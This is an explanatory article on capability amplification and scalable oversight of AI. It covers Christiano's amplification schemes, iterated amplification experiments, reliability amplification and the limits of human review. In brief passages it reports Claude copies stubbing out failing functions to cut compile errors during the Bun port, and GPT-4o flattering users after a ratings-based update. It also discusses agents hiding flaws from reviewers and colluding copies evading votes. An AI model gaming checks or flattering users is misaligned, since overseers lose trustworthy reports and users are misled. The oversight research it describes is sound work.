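# Capability amplification: extending what an overseer of AI can solve and judge

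## What problem does amplifying an overseer address?

Capability amplification is an idea from AI safety research about supervising AI systems on work that no single person could do or check. An overseer is the person or AI system that demonstrates, grades or checks a model's work. Amplification makes a limited overseer more capable by adding assistants, copies, tools and time. An engineer who could never review a thousand-page design alone might manage it with forty assistants who each read a chapter and answer her questions. In most versions, the assistants are copies of an AI model, often the one she is helping to train, so they improve as the model does.

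### How a model learns from a training signal

A machine-learning model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training changes them in many small steps. The direction of each change is determined by the training signal, which is the labels, demonstrations or rewards from which the model learns what counts as good work. A label is the correct answer for an example, such as the digit 7 for a scan of a handwritten seven. A demonstration is a performance of the task, such as a recording of a person steering a robot by remote control, which the model learns to reproduce. A reward is a score for something the model itself produced. Training on rewards is called reinforcement learning. The model tries things, and each update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely.

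Rewards let people train a model on work they can't do well themselves, as long as they can recognise when it is done well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on this. People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model then trains against those predictions, which cost far less than people's time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how reinforcement learning fits into ChatGPT's training. The developers first fine-tune a base model on ideal responses from people or existing models. They then run reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

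All of this assumes that a training signal exists. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal could come from. Winning at Go has an algorithmic signal, because a short program can determine who won. Driving "well" has a human signal, because a person can judge it but no simple program can. Designing a transit system needs a signal "beyond human", because one person can neither do the job nor take in enough of it to grade someone else's attempt. A city could build the system and count passengers for twenty years, but a model would learn little from one grade every twenty years. In 2018, the three researchers knew of no way to train a model to do such tasks much better than a human.

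### Where a person falls short

The simplest reason an overseer can fail is that there is too much to read. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's model Claude to port Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines and that the port took 11 days, with one engineer supervising about 64 copies of the model at the peak. He thought that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than eleven and a half days to read them all, longer than the port took to write.

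Sumner relied on an existing test suite with about a million assertions, and on further copies of Claude, instead of reviewing the port in the ordinary way. These copies saw only each change, without the reasoning behind it, and were told to find what was wrong. He also read much of the code himself and checked whether the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies. The port introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and then broke), and he says the team has fixed them all. He is an interested party, since Anthropic owns Bun and employs him. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, pointed out that by 27 July the port still had no tagged release, although Anthropic's own coding tool had run on it since June. He also counted the open proposals from the project's bot, which somebody must also judge, and found that they had grown from 1,277 to 2,475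 in 18 days.

The same strain appears in ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the pool of reviewers grew by half, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. Reverts and follow-up fixes gave no sign of a sudden drop in quality, though He and colleagues caution that such measures miss many defects. This was a single company, and an unusually keen one, which substituted machine judgement where human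 judgement ran short. Amplifying the overseer would be more demanding, because the machine's help would have to leave the person better able to judge.

More time does not help an overseer who lacks the relevant knowledge. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists this as a separate limit on supervision, alongside the speed at which AI agents work. A regression in the port of Bun from Zig to Rust shows how small the missing knowledge can be. In Zig, an assertion (a line stating that something must be true) is an ordinary function call, so any code inside its brackets runs in every build. The Rust line that replaced it looks almost identical, but the Rust compiler removes all of it from release builds. The code inside the brackets included a necessary step, so the feature worked when developers tested it but broke in the version for users. A reviewer fluent in Zig but new to Rust could have studied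 that line for hours and still approved it.

Sometimes an overseer has both the time and the expertise to check an output, but the flaw does not show in it. For example, a summary of the medical evidence for a drug might leave out the one large trial that found against the drug. The summary would read as smoothly as an honest one, and a cardiologist who read every word would find no false sentence. To discover the omission, she would have to search the literature herself, which is the work she wanted to delegate. This kind of failure is more worrying than the other two because training on human ratings can produce it. A reward that depends on the overseer's judgement penalises only the flaws that the overseer notices.

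### Why an easy measurement does not fill the gap

When developers can't get the right signal, they usually settle for a measurable proxy that correlates with it. The problem is Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. One can write the proxy score as S = V + E, where V is the value people actually want and E is the error in measuring it. Over ordinary outputs, E may be small and random, so S is a decent guide to V. But training raises S in whatever way is easiest, and once the easy gains in V are gone, the easiest way may well be to increase E. Sumner ran into a small version of this problem during the port. He wanted all the code to compile, and copies of Claude began replacing the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which would have lowered the error count without fixing the functions.

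Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2018 that user satisfaction is easy to measure and might be a fair proxy for long-term benefit to society, but that an agent that maximises it may end up manipulating users into giving high ratings. A milder problem of this kind appeared on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal looked useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

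The buttons were one change among several, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from them. The case is useful because every reply was short enough to read, and judging one took no rare expertise. Even so, more raters pressing the same buttons would not have helped. The standard tests looked good, and the users in a small trial liked the model. Only a few expert testers had reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, and the company launched it anyway.

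### Is checking easier than doing?

Human feedback can take a model beyond its overseers only if checking is often easier than doing. Otherwise, people could not grade tasks they were unable to do themselves, and training would stall at about the human level. Checking is often clearly easier. A hard Sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* treats this gap as central to recent progress in AI, and claims that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. That seems about right as a rule of thumb, and it implies that AI progress will lag on tasks that are hard to check.

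Preparation can widen the gap between how hard a task is to do and how hard it is to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of tests makes a program similarly easy to check. Bun already had such tests before it was ported, and they were written in a language the port did not affect. A transit system rarely has an answer key or a set of tests to check it against.

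The assumption also fails outright for some tasks, and fact-checking is the standard example. A fluent writer can make claims faster than anybody can trace them to their sources. Claims about long-run effects are even harder to check. The same essay notes that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

Checking is even harder when the author of the work wants to hide its flaws. A single bad input can prove a program unsafe, but proving it safe takes an argument that covers every input. A careless programmer makes mistakes fairly randomly, so tests have some chance of catching them, but an author who is trying to pass review can put flaws in places the tests don't cover. How far the assumption holds for powerful AI systems therefore depends partly on what those systems are trying to do, which is what the overseer wants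 to find out.

### Two ways to respond

One response is to strengthen the overseer until they can handle the hard task. Christiano and colleagues proposed having a person, with AI assistance, break the task into simpler ones for which a human or algorithmic training signal exists. Other proposals give the person an AI critic, or have two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.

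The other response is to leave the overseer as it is and train the model on easier tasks, which people can check, relying on it to carry over what it learns to tasks they cannot check. (Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor, is closely related.) This approach takes few resources, and models do generalise, often surprisingly well. The objection is that a model that has learned to give the right answer behaves the same as one that has learned to give the answer the overseer will accept, except on tasks that nobody can check. Strengthening the overseer takes more resources per judgement but leaves fewer such tasks, and developers can combine the two approaches.

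Strengthening an overseer can create risks as well as improve safety. Christiano and colleagues wanted training signals for harder tasks so that AI systems could do new things and designers could specify complicated goals without relying on crude proxies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the new capabilities as a hazard, since the same methods could help build systems that people can't reliably monitor. The question is still somewhat hypothetical for frontier systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios and no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such oversight protocols in production.

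### The names

The terms have changed several times. Paul Christiano first used "bootstrapping" and "policy amplification", a policy being a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. By October 2016 he had dropped both as too broad and settled on "capability amplification" for the problem of using one policy to build a better one. "Scalable oversight" dates from the same year, when Dario Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of making limited human oversight sufficient for training. By 2022, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Samuel Bowman and colleagues were applying it to supervising systems that might outperform people at most of the relevant skills. At Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) still used "scalable oversight" in a talk, *Scalable Oversight*, but Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*,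 wrote of "amplified oversight", the challenge of combining people and AI to supervise AI systems even as these surpass human experts. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) treats the two names as interchangeable, while the Singapore Consensus uses "scalable oversight" for techniques that let less capable systems oversee more capable ones. Amplified oversight is the general aim of using AI to help people supervise AI, while capability amplification is the narrower problem of turning a weaker policy into a stronger one.

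## What is capability amplification?

To train a powerful AI system, developers need some account of what they want it to do. Simple goals, such as keeping a bridge from falling down, leave out most of what people care about, and stating human goals in full would be a huge project. Paul Christiano proposed a way around this in *Capability amplification*, an essay he wrote in October 2016 and reposted in 2019. He looked for a procedure that turns a policy into a better one without defining "good" behaviour, much as an editor can improve most drafts without being able to define good prose.

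### The definition

Given a policy A and a time limit, the task is to use A to implement a new policy, A⁺, that is strictly better than A. Implementing A⁺ means running a process that repeatedly receives an observation and responds with an action. The process may start any number of agents that use A, copy them and let them talk to each other. People may also think about the problem themselves, using any other tools they have. They may even ignore A if starting from scratch is easier. When time runs out, the process responds to every further observation with an empty action, "nil", so one way for A⁺ to be better is to get through a longer sequence of observations.

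For concreteness, Christiano set the limit at one day and assumed that A takes one second. The process could then consult A 86,400 times in a row, or far more often if copies run in parallel, so A⁺ can require far more computation than A. This is deliberate, because "better" refers only to behaviour, and a later step, distillation, is meant to reproduce that behaviour with much less computation.

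The generous time limit is important because, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment on Christiano's essay, access to a weaker policy doesn't make the problem easier by itself. If an efficient procedure could strengthen any weak policy, one could start with a neural network with random weights and repeat the procedure until the whole problem was solved. Shah was more hopeful about the time and computation, since a person who thinks for long enough might well do better than people do now.

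To define "better", Christiano writes A ⪰ B, read as "A is at least as good as B", when we are at least as happy with A as with B in any situation that we think might arise in practice. A⁺ is strictly better than A when A⁺ ⪰ A but not A ⪰ A⁺. This is a demanding test. If one policy answers chemistry questions better and another answers legal questions better, neither is at least as good as the other. An A⁺ that solves far harder problems than A can, but gets one easy question wrong that A gets right, also fails the test. Another commenter, Hoagy, suggested comparing averages over the situations one expects, and admitted that this is much weaker. A policy could do well on average and still fail disastrously in a rare situation. Christiano needs the ordering mainly to ask which policies repeated amplification can reach and what obstructions might stop it.

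The starting policy can be as weak as the trivial policy, written ∅, which outputs nil whatever it observes. Its amplification, ∅⁺, is whatever people can do from scratch in a day, so the first round needs no AI.

### Salt and sugar

Christiano's example is a question-answering system A with a twenty-second time limit. When asked whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, A alone replies that it doesn't know.

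A person with access to A first asks how to measure solubility. A replies that one measures how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. She then asks how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, and A answers 360 grams. She asks the same about sugar, and A answers 2 kilograms. Since 2,000 divided by 360 is about 5.6, she answers that sugar is about six times as soluble as salt. By definition, A⁺'s answer is whatever answer she has when the twenty seconds end.

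A could already supply every fact the person used, but it lacked a plan for combining them. She supplied the plan, with some help from A's first reply. The example also shows the method's main weakness, which is that she didn't check A's answers. If A had given the solubility of salt as 3,600 grams per litre, she would have concluded that salt was more soluble. A alone would have answered that it didn't know, so A⁺ would have been worse than A on this question.

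### Four schemes, from a hint to a shared memory

In the salt example, a person decides what to ask. Christiano also describes four schemes in which a copy of A, called the "leader", decides this instead.

In the simplest form of capability amplification, one copy of the agent A receives the observation and writes a hint for a second copy, which has to respond to the observation. The process then deletes the first copy and gives the second both the observation and the hint. Together, the two copies get twice as long to think. Christiano argues only that it doesn't seem hard to write a hint that is better than none.

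In the next scheme, the leader chooses what help it gets. It can create subagents, ask them questions and read their replies before it acts. The hint is the special case of one subagent and one question. The leader can now base a second question on the first answer, as in the salt and sugar example. However, the subagents can't delegate, so each question must be small enough for a single copy of A to answer.

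Recursion removes that limit by letting every agent create subagents. If each agent asks 20 questions, the leader has 20 subagents with one level, 420 with two and 8,420 with three. With no limit at all, and a person in place of A, the tree becomes the idealised system known as HCH. An agent can also pass on a large body of material by including pointers in its message to the agents that hold it.

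*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide up reasoning, gives the example of calculating 351 × 5,019 by dividing the work among people who have fifteen minutes each. The first worker asks for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, then for the sum of 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019, and replies 1,761,669. A separate worker handles each subquestion, sees nothing else and may split it again. To keep the splitting from going on forever, each worker has a budget of calls and passes part of it down with every question. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies language models that similarly open a separate context for a subproblem, solve it there and return only the answer to the computation that needed it.

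Christiano's most powerful scheme adds a large external memory and the ability to run programs on it. The process writes the observation into the memory and tells the leader where to find it. An agent can then ask a subagent whether the data at some location differ from random bytes, without the agent having to read the data. The leader can also output whatever a program returns instead of writing the action itself. The group can therefore handle inputs and outputs too large for any one agent. Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million items, which is too long to pass to the first worker in an ordinary message. Christiano called the scheme "universal", and Ought notes that recursion with pointers can in principle carry out any computation, because each worker needs to perform only one small step.

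Meta-execution is essentially a formalisation of this last scheme, and Christiano later called it his best current proposal. Instead of one agent reading its task and deciding what to do, a group of agents makes the decision by answering a question of the form "What action should we take in context #1?", where #1 is a pointer to the task. The agents open only the parts of the task they need. In Ought's illustration, the task breaks down into words and the words into letters, so one worker might see only that a word begins with "R". The group can therefore analyse, piece by piece, material that would have made a single reader malfunction. The drawback is that every small decision becomes a tree of smaller ones.

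### A present-day version

Some language-model systems now resemble the fourth scheme. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long prompt as a variable in a programming environment. At first, the model gets only basic information about the prompt, such as its length and a short opening passage. It then writes code that searches the text, cuts it up and calls a model on the pieces.

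They tested this on 20 questions that required comparing pairs of entries across about 32,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 alone. With the external memory and code, but no subagents, it scored 43.9. One level of calls to the smaller GPT-5-mini raised this to 58.0, two levels to 65.5 and three to 76.0. The average cost per task was 16 cents for GPT-5 alone and 39 cents with three levels. A rival system that could also make calls, but loaded the whole text into the model, scored 28.4. The memory seems to have mattered at least as much as the subagents.

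Adding levels did not always help. On questions about large bodies of computer code, the score rose to 66.0 with two levels but fell to 58.0 with three, so by Christiano's ordering the three-level system was not at least as good as the two-level one. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated the approach with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level improved accuracy on complex reasoning, but a second level lowered it, and in one case running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. A more powerful scheme gives A more options, but a particular A may use them badly.

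### Amplification with and without decomposition

A person grading a model's work can also become more capable in more ordinary ways, the simplest of which is to take more time. Ought describes a relay in which each worker continues from the previous worker's partial answer, without dividing the task. For three workers, the relay is H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))), where H is a worker, x is the task, the number is how many calls remain and the last argument is the previous worker's partial answer. The relay works as long as the partial answers are short enough to read in the time available.

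Several experts can supply knowledge that one reader lacks. CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, calls this aggregation, and adds that on subjective questions a group gives a more representative training signal than one person. But experts are scarce, and AI assistants read far faster than they do. In the chapter's medical example, a language model reads a large literature and highlights potential treatments for a team of researchers to review. The researchers can reject bad suggestions, but they may never learn of a good treatment the model missed.

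Tools such as calculators, databases and test suites are narrower and often more dependable. A calculator's result doesn't depend on what the user wants it to be. But someone still has to choose what to calculate, and if they choose the wrong calculation, the result can be correct without answering the question they need answered.

Of these sources, only decomposition lets a group finish a task that no member could hold in mind at once. In CeSIA's example, one model finds the relevant studies, another extracts their findings, and experts decide based on the summaries. Decomposition suits tasks whose parts interact little. Designing a transit system is hard to divide because each new line changes the load on the others.

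The chapter says that amplification doesn't require decomposition, though decomposition is so common in this field that people sometimes treat the two as the same thing. By definition, A⁺ only has to be better than A. A hint from a second copy, another hour with the problem or a colleague's second opinion can each achieve that without dividing the task. GPT-5's improvement from 0.1 to 43.9 also required no subagents.

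### More capable, less reliable

Most of these methods add steps, and each step is another chance to fail. Suppose a process takes ten steps, each step independently fails 1% of the time, and any failure ruins the result. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, so the process fails about 9.6% of the time. With a hundred steps, it fails about 63% of the time. A⁺ may therefore solve problems that A cannot and still be much less reliable than A.

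The standard engineering remedy is to compute each result three times and take the majority answer. If three copies each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. It also matters where the vote takes place. A ten-step process with a majority vote at every step fails about 0.3% of the time. Three complete runs with a single vote at the end use the same thirty calls and fail about 2.6% of the time, because errors have already built up within each run.

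### When the copies fail together

The calculation depends on the votes being independent, which may not be true for copies of one model. CeSIA suggests that three instances of the same language model could analyse a patient's symptoms separately and then vote. Running them separately stops one instance from copying another's mistake, but all three had the same training and may have the same gaps.

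Suppose that half of each copy's 1% failure rate comes from questions that defeat every copy. A majority of three then fails about 0.51% of the time, instead of the 0.03% expected if the copies failed independently, and no number of extra copies brings this below 0.5%. If the copies share all their failures, the vote fails 1% of the time, as one copy would, but uses three times the computation. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) reaches the same limit in a more general model of voting, where perfectly correlated systems gain nothing from voting.

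*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the cases in between. Let N agents each be right with probability p, and let ρ be the average correlation between whether one is right and whether another is. The variance of the share that are right is

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

As N grows, this shrinks towards zero if ρ is zero, but levels off at p(1 − p)ρ if ρ is positive. By this measure, N correlated agents are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. In the example where the copies share half their failures, ρ is about 0.5, so a thousand copies are equivalent to about two independent ones.

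Real errors are more correlated on some tasks than on others. Taking the majority answer from several attempts by the same model has raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes this gain to attempts going wrong at different points, and adds that the gain shrinks as a model's single attempts get better.

Having different models vote should help, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models make correlated mistakes, especially if they share a developer or architecture, or if each is accurate. The main measure was how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong, so agreement on correct answers did not inflate it. Replacing a weak voter with a stronger one may therefore make the voters more accurate on average but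 their errors less independent.

### Reliability amplification

Christiano treated reliability as a separate problem, reliability amplification. The goal is to turn a policy that usually behaves well into one of similar capability that fails much less often. His proposed procedure relies on discussion as well as voting. He worries more about copies that stop trying to help than about arithmetic mistakes. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines that an urge to watch the world burn might overcome him on one day in a million. He hopes a group of his copies would want this on only one day in a billion.

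In Christiano's procedure, three agents discuss the problem and each propose an action. Each agent then approves as many of the three proposals as it likes, and the process picks at random among those with the most approvals. A simple majority vote wouldn't work for open-ended tasks, because three good planners may draw three different transit maps.

If each agent has a small chance ε of being bad, the chance that at least two of the three are bad is about 3ε², or 0.03% when ε is 1%. The chance that exactly one is bad is about 3ε, or 3%, so whether the scheme works depends on this case. If the two good agents can't tell good proposals from bad ones, the process in effect picks at random, the bad proposal wins a third of the time, and the overall failure rate stays at about 1%. If they always recognise the bad proposal, the failure rate falls to about 0.03%. Any ability to do better than chance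 brings some improvement, and repeating the procedure might turn a small improvement into a large one.

This form of reliability amplification assumes that the agents have roughly equal ability. A bad agent much cleverer than the other two could propose something with a flaw they can't detect. Long projects are harder, since adopting one agent's first step may commit the group to a plan that only that agent understands. The agents would need to agree on a plan that any of them could continue. Discussion also takes time away from the task, which reduces capability somewhat. Christiano hoped that alternating reliability amplification with capability amplification would produce a net gain in both reliability and capability, which he thought plausible but far from certain.

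Even with discussion, the procedure still relies on copies behaving badly only rarely and independently of one another, so that two good agents are usually present to outvote a bad one. If a situation would lead every copy astray at once, none would object. Christiano gave this problem a separate name, security amplification.

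## How does an amplified overseer train a stronger model?

An amplified overseer, such as a person with several assistants, is usually too slow to use for every task. Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains a single fast model to give the same answers as such a group, a step called distillation. Copies of the improved model then become the person's assistants, which makes the group better, and the model learns from the group again. If this keeps working, the model will eventually answer questions that the person could neither answer nor check alone.

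### The loop

Amplify^H(X) is the person H working with several copies of the model X. To answer a question Q, H asks a subquestion, a copy of X replies, and H uses the reply to choose the next subquestion. After a fixed number of subquestions, H answers Q. The person who worked out whether salt or sugar is more soluble did much the same with A.

At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help. But H can answer some simple questions unaided, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into simple ones, and X learns those answers next. At each point X learns from Amplify^H(X), which is a little better than X alone and improves as X does.

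Training takes far more questions than a person could work through. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model, H′, to imitate H. It learns only H's part of the work, which is choosing subquestions and combining the replies. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers a sample of questions with help from X, and the system records every subquestion, reply and final answer.
2. H′ learns from these records to predict what H would ask and conclude.
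3. H′ takes H's place, and Amplify^H′(X) answers many more questions.
4. X trains on these questions and answers, and learns to produce the answer directly.

H has to keep providing records after the first batch, because X's replies change as it improves and H′ has to learn how H would respond to the new ones.

X gets only the question and the group's final answer, not the subquestions that led to it, so it is free to find its own way to the answer. Similarly, an experienced doctor may recognise at a glance an illness that takes twelve steps to diagnose by the textbook. Christiano and colleagues wanted X to have this freedom because many problems can be divided into parts but are much easier to solve as a whole.

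The loop also takes much less computation than the recursive scheme described earlier, which used 8,420 subagents for three levels of 20 questions each. The loop needs only 20 calls to X, because X has already learned to do the work of the lower levels. The drawback is that a reviewer could approve of every subquestion and still not know how X reaches its answers.

### Learning to shuffle by halves

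One of the 2018 experiments makes it easy to see how the loop gains ground. A permutation σ is a fixed way of shuffling some items. If σ(x) is where item x lands after one shuffle, then σᵏ(x) is where it lands after k shuffles. X had to find σᵏ(x) for as many as 64 items and 63 shuffles, and the only fact H could look up was the effect of a single shuffle. The paper's appendix gives the rule by which H divides the question:

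σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

H finds where the item lands after half the shuffles, then where it goes from there after the same number again, and applies one more shuffle if the total is odd.

Suppose a shuffle of eight items moves 1 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 4, 4 to 7 and 7 to 1. To find where item 1 is after 13 shuffles, H asks X where 1 lands after six, and X answers 4. H then asks where 4 lands after six, and X answers 3. H looks up where one shuffle moves 3 and gets 6. Following item 1 through all 13 shuffles also gives 6.

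If X had learned nothing, H would have to keep halving down to single shuffles, which would take 13 lookups, as many as following the item through the shuffles one at a time. H saves lookups because X learns to answer shorter questions directly. H can handle two or three shuffles with lookups alone. Once X has learned to do these directly, H can handle 4 to 7, then 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63 as X learns each range in turn. Five stages of learning therefore cover every question, and in the later stages H needs only two calls to X and at most one lookup per question.

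Mistakes can spread upwards through these stages. Suppose X is wrong 1% of the time on two or three shuffles, mistakes are independent, and higher stages neither add nor correct any. The group's answers for four to seven shuffles are then wrong about 2% of the time, and its answers for 32 to 63 shuffles about 15% of the time, since each depends on 16 answers from the lowest stage. In the experiment, X was always somewhat less accurate than the group it was copying, and the group was slightly less accurate than X was one stage down. The loop worked because accuracy at the lowest stage quickly approached 100%, so the stages above could rely on its answers.

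### Five toy problems

The other four problems were working out the value of a variable from a chain of definitions, adding up a function over every input that matches a pattern, finding the root of the tree that contains a given point, and finding the distance between two points in a network. H was a hand-written program, and no person took part in any of the problems. The program divided each question by a fixed rule and received correct answers to a few basic questions, such as whether two points are neighbours.

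The rule for the network problem is less tidy than halving, and perhaps closer to how people work. H asks X for the first step on the shortest route, then gets a second candidate by either asking X again or picking a random neighbour of the starting point. H discards any candidate that isn't a neighbour. If both survive, it asks X about distances and keeps the one closer to the destination. When the replies contradict each other, H can return a question mark instead of an answer, a safeguard the person in the salt example lacked.

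Christiano and colleagues compared the loop with ordinary supervised learning, in which the same kind of model trains on true answers. The loop solved all five problems and was at worst modestly slower than supervised learning. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while the loop needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, depending on the problem. If a human expert had to supply the examples, supplying enough for the loop would be expensive but possible, while supplying enough for supervised learning would be impossible.

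The loop needed roughly twice as much computation per question, because producing an answer takes about as much computation as learning from it. The group makes three to ten calls to X and H′ to produce each answer, and X then trains on that answer about ten times. The researchers generated answers on a second machine while X trained, so the whole process took no longer.

The researchers acknowledged three simplifications. A program divided the questions, so the results don't show whether people can divide interesting real problems, or whether a model could learn how they do it. The problems also had known answers, which made the results easy to check, but the method is meant for problems whose answers nobody knows. Finally, X copied the group's answers, whereas in many applications the researchers expected to learn a reward from the group and train X to maximise it.

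The fourth simplification concerns which questions X practises on. X has to train on every kind of subquestion that H might ask, as well as on the questions people care about. In the experiments, the researchers chose the mix of questions so that each subquestion came up reasonably often. In the paper's example of comparing two transit systems, the subquestions include how often trains would be late, how much construction would disrupt the city and what interest the city would pay on its debt. Somebody would have to anticipate all of these, or build a system to do so.

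### AlphaGo Zero keeps score

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) points out that this loop closely resembles the way DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go. AlphaGo Zero has a fast function, p, that suggests moves, and another, v, that predicts who will win. To choose a move, it runs 1,600 steps of a search that uses p and v to explore how the game might continue. Training teaches p to predict what the search will choose. As p improves, the search improves too, which gives p a better target to learn from. The search corresponds to Amplify^H(X), and p and v correspond to X.

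The general method, in which a policy learns to copy a search that uses the policy itself, is called expert iteration. Christiano and colleagues describe their own method as very similar, except that it has no external objective. The rules of Go determine who won a game even if both players moved at random, so actual results will eventually correct v's errors, however large. Nothing similar corrects X if H combines the answers badly. When a commenter raised this difference, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said that this was part of the reason for running the experiments.

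Most of today's reasoning models are also trained using a score. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025), the model earns 1 if its final answer matches the known answer and 0 if not, with a penalty if all the code it writes along the way fails. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a loop that looks even more like iterated amplification. The developers train a language model by reinforcement learning until it stops improving, use its responses to train a better starting model, and repeat the process on harder tasks. But the rewards come from correct final answers and from tests that code must pass.

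Breaking a problem down doesn't remove the need to score the answers. In *LADDER* (2025), a model writes easier versions of a problem it cannot solve and works its way up, but a check on its answers determines what it learns. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) makes the same distinction between its own method and expert iteration. There, a model makes up programming problems and an interpreter runs the code to get the answers, so the labels are correct regardless of what the model would have answered.

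Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, argued that the score keeps AlphaGo aiming to win. He imagined a neural network that plays slightly better Go the longer it runs. One could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 rounds, run that for another 200 rounds, and so on. The result need not keep getting better at winning, even though that was the original network's aim. The original may stop improving after a while or settle on bad moves, and nothing in the procedure would reveal this, because the only measure of how well the network plays is its own evaluation. He concluded that amplification works only to the extent that the system being amplified could become very smart by running for longer.

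Christiano accepted most of this, including that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't regard this as a strong objection, because he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions we face, even if each had only a short time. Yudkowsky was willing to believe that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do nice things. But the people in the proposal work for a day at most, and he doubted that any number of such days could achieve the same.

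The 2018 experiments answer only part of the objection. They show that a loop with no outside score can be stable, which wasn't obvious beforehand. But for permutations, only the true answers fit both the halving rule and the lookups, so a loop that satisfies the rule at every stage must produce the true answers. There is no such rule for weighing shorter journeys against demolished houses in a city. If the people in the loop weigh these things badly, the loop could settle stably on a bad answer.

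### Later tests of the loop

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, ran a version of the loop that shows more clearly where it breaks. Their models answer the parts of a harder problem, a fixed rule combines the answers into a label, the models train on the labels, and the process repeats. The loop extended addition from numbers of at most seven digits to numbers of up to 23, and finding a route through a maze from one room to as many as 13. Training the same models on their own direct answers to the hard problems achieved little or nothing on either task.

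Their analysis explains why. Let ε be the share of labels for which the model got at least one part wrong, and ξ the share for which the rule would give a wrong answer even if every part were right. The share of wrong labels is then at most ε + ξ. So even labels with many errors are more accurate than the model's direct answers if ε + ξ is below the error rate of those answers.

Weak models had trouble with ε. A model that navigated a single room 99.4% of the time ended up averaging 80.9% accuracy on mazes of two to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% ended up at 19.4%. Compounding errors make this gap less surprising. If a route through 13 rooms needed 13 independent successes, the better model would complete it 92% of the time and the weaker one 5%.

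A rule for combining partial answers can fail even when each partial answer is right. Shin and colleagues added long numbers by splitting them into blocks, adding each pair of blocks and joining the results. For 1160 + 2245, the blocks give 33 and 105, and joining them gives 33105 instead of 3405, because the rule doesn't carry the 1. Training a model on sums produced this way improved it at first and then made it worse. When the researchers removed every example with a carry between blocks, progress resumed, and the model learned to handle those carries too, perhaps because it had seen carries inside blocks.

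Removing bad examples worked less well on a task that asked for the longest run of one repeated symbol. The rule compares the longest run in each half of a string and picks the longer, so it misses any longer run that crosses the middle. The model's overall accuracy was high, but its accuracy was close to zero on strings where the true run was three symbols longer than any run in either half. More rounds wouldn't help, because the labels never include the right answers for those strings. I think this is the most worrying of the three failures for real work, because an overseer who looked only at average accuracy would miss it.

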